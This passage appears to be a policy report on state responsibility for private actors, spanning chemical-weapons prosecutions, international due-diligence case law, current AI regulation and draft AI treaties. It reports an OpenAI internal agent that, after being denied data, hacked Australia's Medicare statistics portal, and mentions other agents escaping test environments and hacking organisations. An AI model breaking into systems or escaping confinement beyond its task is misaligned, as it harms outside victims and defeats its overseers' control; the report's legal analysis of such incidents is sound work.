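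In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted all three companies and two managers. According to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), the fines came to about €920,000, of which only €200,000 took effect immediately. One manager received a four-month suspended sentence and the other a 12-month custodial sentence. In a similar Dutch case, Duane Morris reported that a Rotterdam court convicted a manager over exports of acetone to Syria but acquitted the company because it had been wound up before the prosecution began. A law that punished only companies would have led to no convictions in that case.

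The Belgian case shows that a complete set of laws does not prevent every breach. The laws still worked to some extent, because the authorities could bring charges without proving any link to a weapon. The weak point was the border, where a customs officer had to recognise a restricted chemical among ordinary industrial goods.

### *Bond v. United States*: a ban that covered too much

Carol Anne Bond's attempts to poison her husband's lover would normally have been a case for the local police. The victim called them repeatedly, but they took no action and eventually told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors put cameras around the victim's house and filmed Bond stealing mail and putting one of the chemicals in the exhaust of the victim's car. Federal prosecutors then charged Bond with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon.

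A federal appeals court accepted that Bond's conduct fitted the American statute's definition of a chemical weapon, but admitted that this reading turned every kitchen cupboard in America into a "potential chemical weapons cache".

All nine justices of the US Supreme Court voted in 2014 to overturn the conviction, but for different reasons. The six in the majority thought that nobody would ordinarily say Bond had used a chemical weapon. They said the same substances might count as chemical weapons if used to poison a city's water supply. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the Act plainly covered Bond and that the majority had rewritten it. He would have held that Congress had no power to pass such a law merely because the country had signed a treaty. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed with him about the result and also wanted limits on the treaty power.

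The Act has survived so far, although Scalia predicted that it would fail because people could no longer tell what it prohibited. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions under it, including one for making ricin. The earlier prosecutions that the majority listed mostly involved terrorist plots or very dangerous substances, and its reading left those untouched.

The constitutional question is still open, as the Congressional Research Service noted in its analysis of the ruling. It matters less for regulating industry than for punishing domestic crimes. The government had given up the argument that Congress could punish Bond under its power to regulate trade between the states, so it had to rely on the treaty. A law on companies that sell AI models across the country could rest on the trade power instead of a treaty.

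A clause limiting the offence to mass harm would have kept Bond out of federal court, but it might have made it harder to prosecute someone caught at an early stage with a small amount of nerve agent.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Cases like these are good evidence of how people get around controls and of whether prosecutors have a charge to bring. A single case can also disprove a general claim. The Belgian exports show that breaches can happen in a country with full legislation, and van Anraat's conviction shows that a supplier can be convicted even without a treaty.

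Case histories are poor evidence of how often laws deter people. A company that turns away a suspicious customer seldom makes the news, and someone who decides against buying a poison because of the likely sentence leaves no court record. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so the number of convictions does not give a success rate.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Most involve a failure, because a plot that police stop early may end in a minor charge or stay secret. Governments may prefer to keep intelligence operations out of court, as the Tinner case shows. More of the known cases come from countries with open courts and investigative journalists, so there are probably many like the Belgian one in places where nobody has compared the trade figures.

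Routine declarations and inspections under weapons treaties uncovered none of the five cases. This is weaker evidence against those systems than it may seem, because three of the cases involved conduct before 2004 that the treaties then in force did not cover, and the other two involved chemicals that firms do not have to declare. Declarations and inspections are also meant to keep lawful plants compliant, and when they succeed there is no case to report.

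## What courts have held about states that fail to control private actors

Since 1872, international courts and arbitrators have decided a handful of claims that a state failed to control a private actor, such as a shipyard, a smelter or a pulp company. Prosecutors in The Hague and Antwerp charged the people and companies that sold the chemicals, but no other country brought an international claim against the Dutch or Belgian government for failing to stop the sales.

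### Attribution and failure to prevent

A state can be responsible for harm involving a private actor in two ways. The first is attribution, in which the law treats the private act as the state's own. A state is responsible for the acts of its army, ministries and other organs, and for those of private people who act on its instructions or under its control. Licensing a company does not by itself make the state responsible for everything the company does. The second is failure to prevent, in which the act remains private but the state is responsible for its own omission, such as leaving an industry unregulated or ignoring a warning.

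In 1980, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible on two grounds for the seizure and occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The Court found no proof that the militants were acting for the state when they attacked in November 1979, but it held Iran responsible at that stage for failing to protect the embassy. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) notes that Iran knew of the danger and had the capacity to act. The Court treated the militants' conduct as Iran's own once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and the government had kept it going.

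Attribution will rarely help a country harmed by a commercial AI system. A frontier AI developer trains and tests models for its own purposes, and a government that merely allows this is not directing it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* favours applying existing international law to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but accepts that their actions are not directly attributable to a state. A claim would therefore usually have to concern what the government did or failed to do about the developer.

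### From the *Alabama* to the climate opinion

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but Confederate agents ordered warships from private British shipyards. Laird's of Birkenhead built one of them, the *Alabama*. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it sailed in July 1862 before officials carried out an order to detain it. It took on guns near the Azores, then captured or destroyed more than 60 American vessels, most of them merchant ships.

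In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States sent their dispute over the *Alabama* and other ships to arbitration and agreed on the rules. One rule required a neutral state to use "due diligence" to stop anyone equipping a ship that the state had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly country. The arbitrators, sitting in Geneva, held in 1872 that the care a government owes is proportionate to the risk. They rejected the argument that British law had given ministers too little power to act, and ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the losses the ships had caused. Parliament had already passed a stricter statute in 1870.

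Britain never accepted that the agreed rules had been law in 1862, which limits the award as a precedent. But the case is still the closest of these to an arms control problem, because a private manufacturer was selling a weapon and the government had been warned.

The *Trail Smelter* case concerned a private smelter in British Columbia whose sulphur dioxide drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible and set limits on the plant's emissions. Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide how careful Canada should have been. The decision is therefore better evidence that a duty exists than of how much effort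 that duty requires.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". The Court said that control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. It inferred that knowledge from Albania's close watch on the strait and from expert testimony that Albanian lookouts would have noticed minelaying. The Court found that Albania had failed to warn the ships, and later ordered it to pay about £844,000.

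In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention, although it did not attribute the genocide itself to Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court found that these forces were not organs of Serbia and that Bosnia had not shown that Serbia had instructed or controlled the operation. But the authorities in Belgrade had armed and financed the forces, had unusual influence over them, and knew or should have known of the serious risk of genocide, yet did nothing to prevent it.

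The Court added that a state cannot excuse inaction by arguing that its efforts would have failed. But to receive compensation, Bosnia had to show that Serbian efforts would have prevented the killings. It could not show this, so Serbia did not have to pay any.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) is closer to ordinary regulation. Uruguay had authorised a Finnish company, Botnia, to build a mill on a river that forms its border with Argentina. The Court held that the duty to prevent pollution requires a state to adopt rules and enforce them against public and private operators, including by monitoring those operators. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in time. But Argentina did not prove that the mill had caused unlawful pollution, and the Court refused to order the mill closed.

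The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets a plan for its greenhouse gas emissions and must pursue domestic measures to carry it out. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, states must use due diligence in doing so, "including in relation to activities carried out by private actors". Suitable measures may include legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, with enough vigilance to make them work. The duty of due diligence is an obligation of conduct, as in the deep-sea mining opinion.

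The opinion also distinguishes attribution from failure to prevent. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that a private firm's emissions are not attributable to the state, but the state may be responsible for failing to regulate them. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the Court's example of a state that does not take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions. This is the Court's clearest statement that failing to regulate companies can itself be a wrongful act. The opinion is limited as a precedent because advisory opinions do not bind states and, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes, the Court made no finding against any country.

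### What a claimant would have to prove

Together, these decisions suggest that a claim depends on what the state knew, what it could have done, how serious the harm was and what measures it took. No court has laid down a single test for every private activity.

Knowledge is easiest to prove when someone has sent a warning, as the American minister did over the *Alabama*. Without a warning, a court may infer knowledge from the circumstances, as the court did in *Corfu Channel*. The Genocide Convention's duty to prevent also applies to a state that should normally have learned of a serious risk. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and it prevents a government from avoiding responsibility by not asking questions.

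A state's capacity includes its legal powers, money, expertise and influence. The climate opinion sets a lower standard for poorer states, but a wealthy state would struggle to defend itself by saying it lacked the necessary statute, since the Geneva arbitrators rejected that defence in 1872. Under *Bosnia v. Serbia*, political influence over a group may count even without formal authority.

Minor damage may not support a claim, as the wording of *Trail Smelter* suggests. A grave risk raises the standard of care that states must meet, which is why the ICJ called the standard for climate measures "stringent".

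The court then compares what the state did with what a reasonable state in its position would have done, rather than simply deferring to the government's own view. A Columbia Law School commentary on the climate opinions quotes the ICJ as saying that the question "should be determined objectively".

### How this differs from a treaty duty to legislate

The duty to pass a criminal law under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is an obligation of result. A state party without such a law is in breach even if nobody there has ever tried to make a chemical weapon. Another party does not need evidence of a plot, an injury or what ministers knew to prove the breach.

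Under a general duty to prevent harm, a state's failure to pass a law is only evidence that it was careless. The claimant usually also has to wait until the harm occurs. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Environmental law has some exceptions, such as the duty to inform a neighbour about a risky project. Uruguay broke that duty even though it was not proven to have caused damage.

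The general duty of reasonable care needs no list of chemicals or models, so it can cover dangers that the drafters of treaties did not foresee, and it applies to enforcement as well as legislation. After the Belgian exports to Syria, a complaint about missing legislation would have failed, but one about careless customs checks would at least have been arguable. However, a government cannot easily tell in advance how many inspectors or what licensing rules would satisfy the duty.

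### Whether the general duty covers digital harm

Most of these cases depended on a specific treaty or on environmental law. States disagree about whether a general rule also obliges them to stop private hackers, or AI systems, from harming other countries. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) counted more than 25 states, including France, Germany and Japan, that had referred to due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. Argentina and Israel said no such obligation existed. The United States, Britain and New Zealand had not found enough evidence that states accept it as law.

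Supporters of a binding duty rely mainly on *Corfu Channel*, where the Court spoke of "every State's obligation" and did not limit the rule to mines or the sea. They also argue that a state's exclusive authority over its territory carries a duty to protect others from what happens there. Without such a duty, a victim often has no claim, because international law mostly does not bind hackers. In May 2021, for example, the criminal group DarkSide attacked an American fuel pipeline company with ransomware. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind it, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the group appeared to be based there. A binding duty would give the United States a legal basis for that complaint.

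Opponents reply that supporters read too much into the cases. Albania had conceded the principle in *Corfu Channel*, so the parties did not argue about it. *Pulp Mills* concerned environmental law, and in *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court expressly declined to say whether a general duty to prevent exists. A customary rule requires widespread practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, but much of what governments do in cyberspace is secret. Some of what they do also counts against such a rule. For example, an intelligence agency may watch an attack without stopping it, because intervening would reveal what the agency can see.

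A duty to watch for harm also raises practical objections. Huge volumes of traffic cross a country's networks, and the duty could give an authoritarian government an excuse for surveillance. UN expert groups have instead agreed on a voluntary norm. Under their 2021 report, a state should take reasonable steps once it is aware of wrongful activity or another state has notified it in good faith, but it need not monitor everything on its territory. States that accept a binding duty disagree about what a government must know before the duty applies. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland would include what it should have known, whereas Japan says the duty applies at least when a government has received credible notice.

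AI agents make it harder to show that harm was foreseeable. Just Security argues that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents, whether harm comes from malfunction or misuse. But it also notes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and an agent may act unpredictably. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a regulator can require secure testing without predicting which computer an agent will attack. Governments will also find it harder to call such accidents unforeseeable as evidence of them accumulates.

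The conference paper *From Compute to Coercion* suggests that a state might exercise due diligence by requiring cloud and computing providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and, in some cases, restrict access. The paper does not claim that companies themselves owe a general duty of this kind under international law.

Supporters have a reasonable case, but the United States and Britain refuse to accept a binding rule, which seriously weakens that case. The United States has more leading AI developers than any other country, so a claim about a frontier model is likely to be against a government that denies the rule exists.

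The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, may clarify the question. It took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). In her first report, which the Commission debated in July 2026, she acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to different fields, possibly including digital technology.

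Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, warned in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* against simply extending environmental rules to everything else. He urged closer study of when a state "ought to have known" of a risk, and suggested that governments should be expected to know more as technology improves. He also said the Commission had not yet drawn a clear line between the duties of states and those of private actors. An earlier study group at the International Law Association gave up because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields of law. The Commission's projects usually take years, and its conclusions bind states only if states adopt them in a treaty, though courts often cite them.

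### Who can complain, and why few states do

The injured state usually brings the claim. A hospital or company generally cannot, so its government has to decide whether to take up the case. Some duties, including certain climate obligations, are owed to all states. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that when such a duty is breached, an uninjured state may demand that the breach stop and not happen again, but may not claim reparation for itself.

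A state that loses must end any continuing breach and repair the harm through restitution, compensation or "satisfaction", which can be an apology or a court's finding. Compensation is the hardest to obtain. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* notes that a claimant can establish responsibility without proving causation, but must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between breach and damage to obtain reparation. Bosnia's claim for compensation failed because it did not prove this nexus.

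An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the other state meet its obligations. They must be proportionate, and the injured state must first call on the other to comply. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* doubts that hacking back would be a proportionate response to another state's lack of diligence, and warns that countermeasures could escalate a dispute when the two states disagree about the law.

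Claims are rare mainly because no international court can hear a case without both states' consent. The *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* disputes reached arbitrators because the governments signed agreements to arbitrate. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1986, so a state suing it there would need either a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute or American consent to the case.

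States also have political reasons not to bring claims. The respondent may be an ally, and the evidence may come from intelligence that the claimant does not want to reveal. A government may also fear that other countries will use a broad duty against it the next time hackers operate from its territory. Pursuing the company under national law is often quicker.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

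An OpenAI AI agent broke into an Australian government website early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, it hacked the statistics reporting service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

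OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

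Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the breach unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He said the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data.

If Australia wanted to hold the United States responsible, it could not attribute the agent's actions to the United States unless the American government had directed the agent, and nothing published suggests that it did. Australia would have to argue instead that the United States failed to prevent the harm, and would first have to persuade a court that the duty to prevent covers digital harm. It would also need to show that the agent operated from American territory or under American control. That seems likely, but a company can run its tests in a data centre abroad.

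Capacity would be the easiest element to prove, because OpenAI is an American company and the United States has the legal powers and expertise to regulate it.

Knowledge would be much harder to prove. The published timeline contains no sign that American officials knew of the intrusion while it was happening. Australia could argue that they should have foreseen such an accident, and might cite *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), which was written after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped confinement during internal testing. But OpenAI made that disclosure in July, a month after the Medicare breach, so it is not evidence of what American officials knew in June. Australia's own published position on cyberspace also makes this argument harder, because it refers to a state that is "aware" of a wrongful act, which suggests actual knowledge.

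The harm may also have been too small. The agent read files, obtained a list of other files and created a small test file on the server, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept access. Statistics about groups of patients fall far short of the "serious consequence" that *Trail Smelter* required. The claim would look stronger if investigators confirmed damage elsewhere. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

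Australia's best argument would be that the United States had taken too few measures, because no federal statute had made OpenAI contain its internal agents or warn a foreign victim promptly. Scholars who favour a broad duty say that it includes a basic legal framework, such as requiring companies to report cyber incidents. The United States would reply that it already punishes hacking and that international law requires nothing more. A computer crime statute only partly answers Australia's argument, because it usually depends on a person's intent and OpenAI's staff may not have meant the agent to break in.

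Even if Australia won, it would probably receive little more than a finding in its favour, because it could show hardly any damage. It has focused instead on the company and its own laws. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A government taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws planned for 2027 may require AI companies to report such incidents.

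A later case could be stronger because the US government can no longer say it is unaware of the risk. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in September 2026. If another internal agent shut down a foreign hospital's systems, the victim could cite that warning and the serious harm. American officials have also said that a state must take reasonable steps once another state has notified it of harmful activity from its territory, although they regard this as policy rather than law.

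## Laws in force that make governments supervise AI developers

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Australia took part in the negotiations, but the treaty did not help it after the Medicare breach because, as of October 2026, Australia had not signed the treaty and it was not yet in force.

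### A treaty that lets each party choose how to handle companies

Under Article 3(1) of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that assesses welfare claims. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the Convention's main principles and obligations to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

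The second option requires much less than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states must pass a criminal law. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024), the duty to address risks from private actors is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can count. Ian Barber of Global Partners Digital, a campaign group that observed the talks, warned in CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) that these measures could amount to self-regulation. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) finds the two options hard to tell apart and argues that the treaty obliges states to regulate private actors, including through preventive measures. Even on her reading, the treaty requires no specific statute that an outsider could check for, so the duty is closer to an obligation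 of conduct than to one of result.

The compromise is weaker than the first two public drafts, from June 2022 and February 2023, which covered AI activities by both public and private actors. A July 2023 draft dropped this direct coverage. Stoyanova could not establish which governments were responsible for the change, because their negotiating positions are confidential.

Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that an American-led effort to limit the Council of Europe's AI treaty to public bodies brought the talks to a stalemate in January 2024. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain also threatened not to sign. The European Commission insisted on including companies, according to globalgovernance.eu's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*. That March, negotiators agreed to let each state choose how to address private companies.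 The Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

The United States resisted a treaty duty to regulate companies even though the treaty set no technical limits and provided for no inspectors. A stricter treaty would probably meet more resistance, unless governments came to see the risks differently.

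### One ratification and three declarations

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, showed no other ratifications and listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China.

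Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway and the EU chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, which the EU will do through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The other signatories don't have to declare their choice until they ratify, so the American and British choices are still unknown.

The Convention does not cover national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. A party also does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. If a company sold a model to both hospitals and an intelligence agency, a party would have to apply the Convention only to the hospitals' use.

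The Convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test in which an agent copied patients' records. But the EU's declaration refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, and does not mention developing or testing them.

Governments will meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss problems and make recommendations. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public and private actors. It must also give an independent national body the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance, much as the nuclear convention requires a competent authority. The Convention has no inspectors, and companies do not have to declare anything to the Conference. Governments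 must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Amendments take effect only when every party has accepted them, so the Convention would be a poor place for a compute threshold that needs regular revision.

### Powers that governments already have

The Convention lets its parties choose how to implement it, so its effect on a developer will depend on national law. The table compares the main powers over developers in late 2026. It leaves out company pledges such as the White House Joint Commitment, which are not legally binding.

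| Jurisdiction | Licence before release | Declaration or notice | Inspection or test | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Yes, for the most advanced models and for serious incidents | Yes, including access to source code | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| United States, federal | No general requirement; export controls can have a similar effect | No general duty | Voluntary access before release | Through export controls |
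| California | No | Yes, including risk summaries and serious incidents | No | No; fines only |
| China | In practice, for many public services | Yes, for many public services | Yes | Yes, for public services |
| United Kingdom | No | No, except for some company takeovers | Voluntary | No specific power |

### The European Union: strong powers over models on the market

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

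These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

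An OPCW inspector checks a factory against its declaration, and an AI Office evaluator could check a developer against its risk assessment in much the same way. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office's first tool of choice is technical dialogue with developers, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's work.

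Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. The Act does require checks before sale for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, but the company usually does them itself. A package of amendments has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same package bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images from 2 December 2026. The EU can therefore ban a narrow class of AI products while supervising the rest, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals.

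The first serious test of the new powers concerns models that were not on the market. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Its questions included whether any victims were in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

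The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission gives this view some support in its guidance, where it tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. The argument is weaker for an experimental agent that the company never meant to sell.

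Chemical regulators have less of this problem because production can trigger a declaration even if the plant sells nothing. An AI treaty that used market release as its trigger would not cover accidents with internal agents, such as the Medicare breach.

### The United States: wide export powers, few rules for developers

Federal law has no general licensing system for AI models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New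 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

The episode is good evidence that the US government can take a released model off the market at short notice without a new statute, but much weaker evidence that it has a working licensing system. A British laboratory that wants to handle a Schedule 1 chemical applies for a licence under a statute. The US administration, according to The Information, was still refusing to release information on its framework in early November. A foreign government would find it hard to tell whether such a framework met a treaty duty.

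Export controls cover only technology that leaves the country or that foreigners obtain inside it. They are therefore powerful against a product sold worldwide, but they do not clearly allow officials to inspect a laboratory's safety measures or to stop American staff from training a model for internal use.

The United States briefly had a declaration system for AI developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make companies report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their protection of model weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can therefore create something close to a chemical industry declaration without Congress, although no court ruled on whether the 1950 law authorized this. A successor can also abolish it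 immediately.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

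SB 53 therefore covers some internal use, while the EU Act's coverage of such use is disputed. But SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach on that ground. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not give the state power to inspect a developer or stop a release.

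Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Their main differences bear directly on what a treaty could ask for:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
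- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is licensing in the full sense.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. The Commerce Department is a practical choice of regulator because it already escorts OPCW inspectors around private factories, but it also promotes American exports. The nuclear convention requires states to keep the regulator independent of any body that promotes the industry, and an AI treaty with the same rule might require Congress to put the regulator elsewhere.

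### China and Britain

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Formally, this is a filing, but in practice regulators can block a launch until they are satisfied. They can also inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

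The system shows that a government can review a large number of models before the public uses them. But the government built it to control content, and passing the review is little evidence that a model could not help someone make a pathogen. The Measures also do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. They would not cover a research agent used only inside a company in Hangzhou, and a US federal framework for model releases has the same gap.

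Britain has considerable testing expertise but little legal power over frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release by agreement with the companies, and no law written for this purpose requires them to agree. The government announced in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models. The closest existing duty is in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire control of certain AI businesses. The Act lets ministers block such a deal but gives them no power over the release of a model.

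### What a treaty could ask of the states that host developers

Existing law most easily justifies a duty of notice. The EU, California and China all require companies to hand over information about their models, and the US federal government did so until 2025. The EU, California and the former federal rule all based their thresholds on training compute, which suggests that officials can administer a numerical trigger. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so governments would first have to agree on one.

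Compulsory testing is practical too, but the best legal basis for it is in the EU, which hosts few of the leading developers. The EU can refuse a company access to 27 national markets, but it cannot send evaluators into a data centre in Texas if the company keeps the model off the European market. A treaty would depend on the host state to test models that a company uses only internally, and American testers currently work by invitation. Congress could partly fix this by letting officials seek court warrants for AI laboratories, as they already can for chemical plants.

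Governments can also halt a release. The EU and China have written rules for this, and the United States has done it. These powers all apply to distribution or public use. None of the rules in the table gives a government a specific power to stop a training run or requires a company to obtain a licence before starting one. The Chinese authorities could probably stop a company by other means, but other governments could not find that power in a statute or check how officials used it.

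If a treaty required licences for training, both main host states would therefore have to pass new laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it, so a delay like the one in applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms is likely.

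## Draft treaties that would have states license, declare and restrict frontier AI

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several treaties that would oblige governments to control the training of large AI models. None is binding, so they cannot show that the rules would work or that states would accept them. They do show which rules can be put into treaty language, because drafters have to specify numbers, responsible offices and deadlines, which readers can then check for gaps.

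The longest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. MIRI expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

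### What each text would require of states and firms

The earliest plan draws on civil aviation. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, which they call jurisdictional certification. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the organisation's standards in national law and show that it could enforce them. The enforcement test matters because official counts of chemical weapons laws can include statutes that nobody applies.

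In the version they sketch, each country would issue three kinds of licence. One would cover developing and releasing any model that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The others would cover firms that train large models and data centres that hold more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before building a model, a developer would have to tell its national regulator about the training method, data and hardware. A data centre that rented chips to an unlicensed developer would face penalties and could lose its own licence.

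Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The US Federal Aviation Administration can similarly bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of international safety standards. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions themselves a condition of certification, so that a government that exempted a friendly country would risk losing its own certificate.

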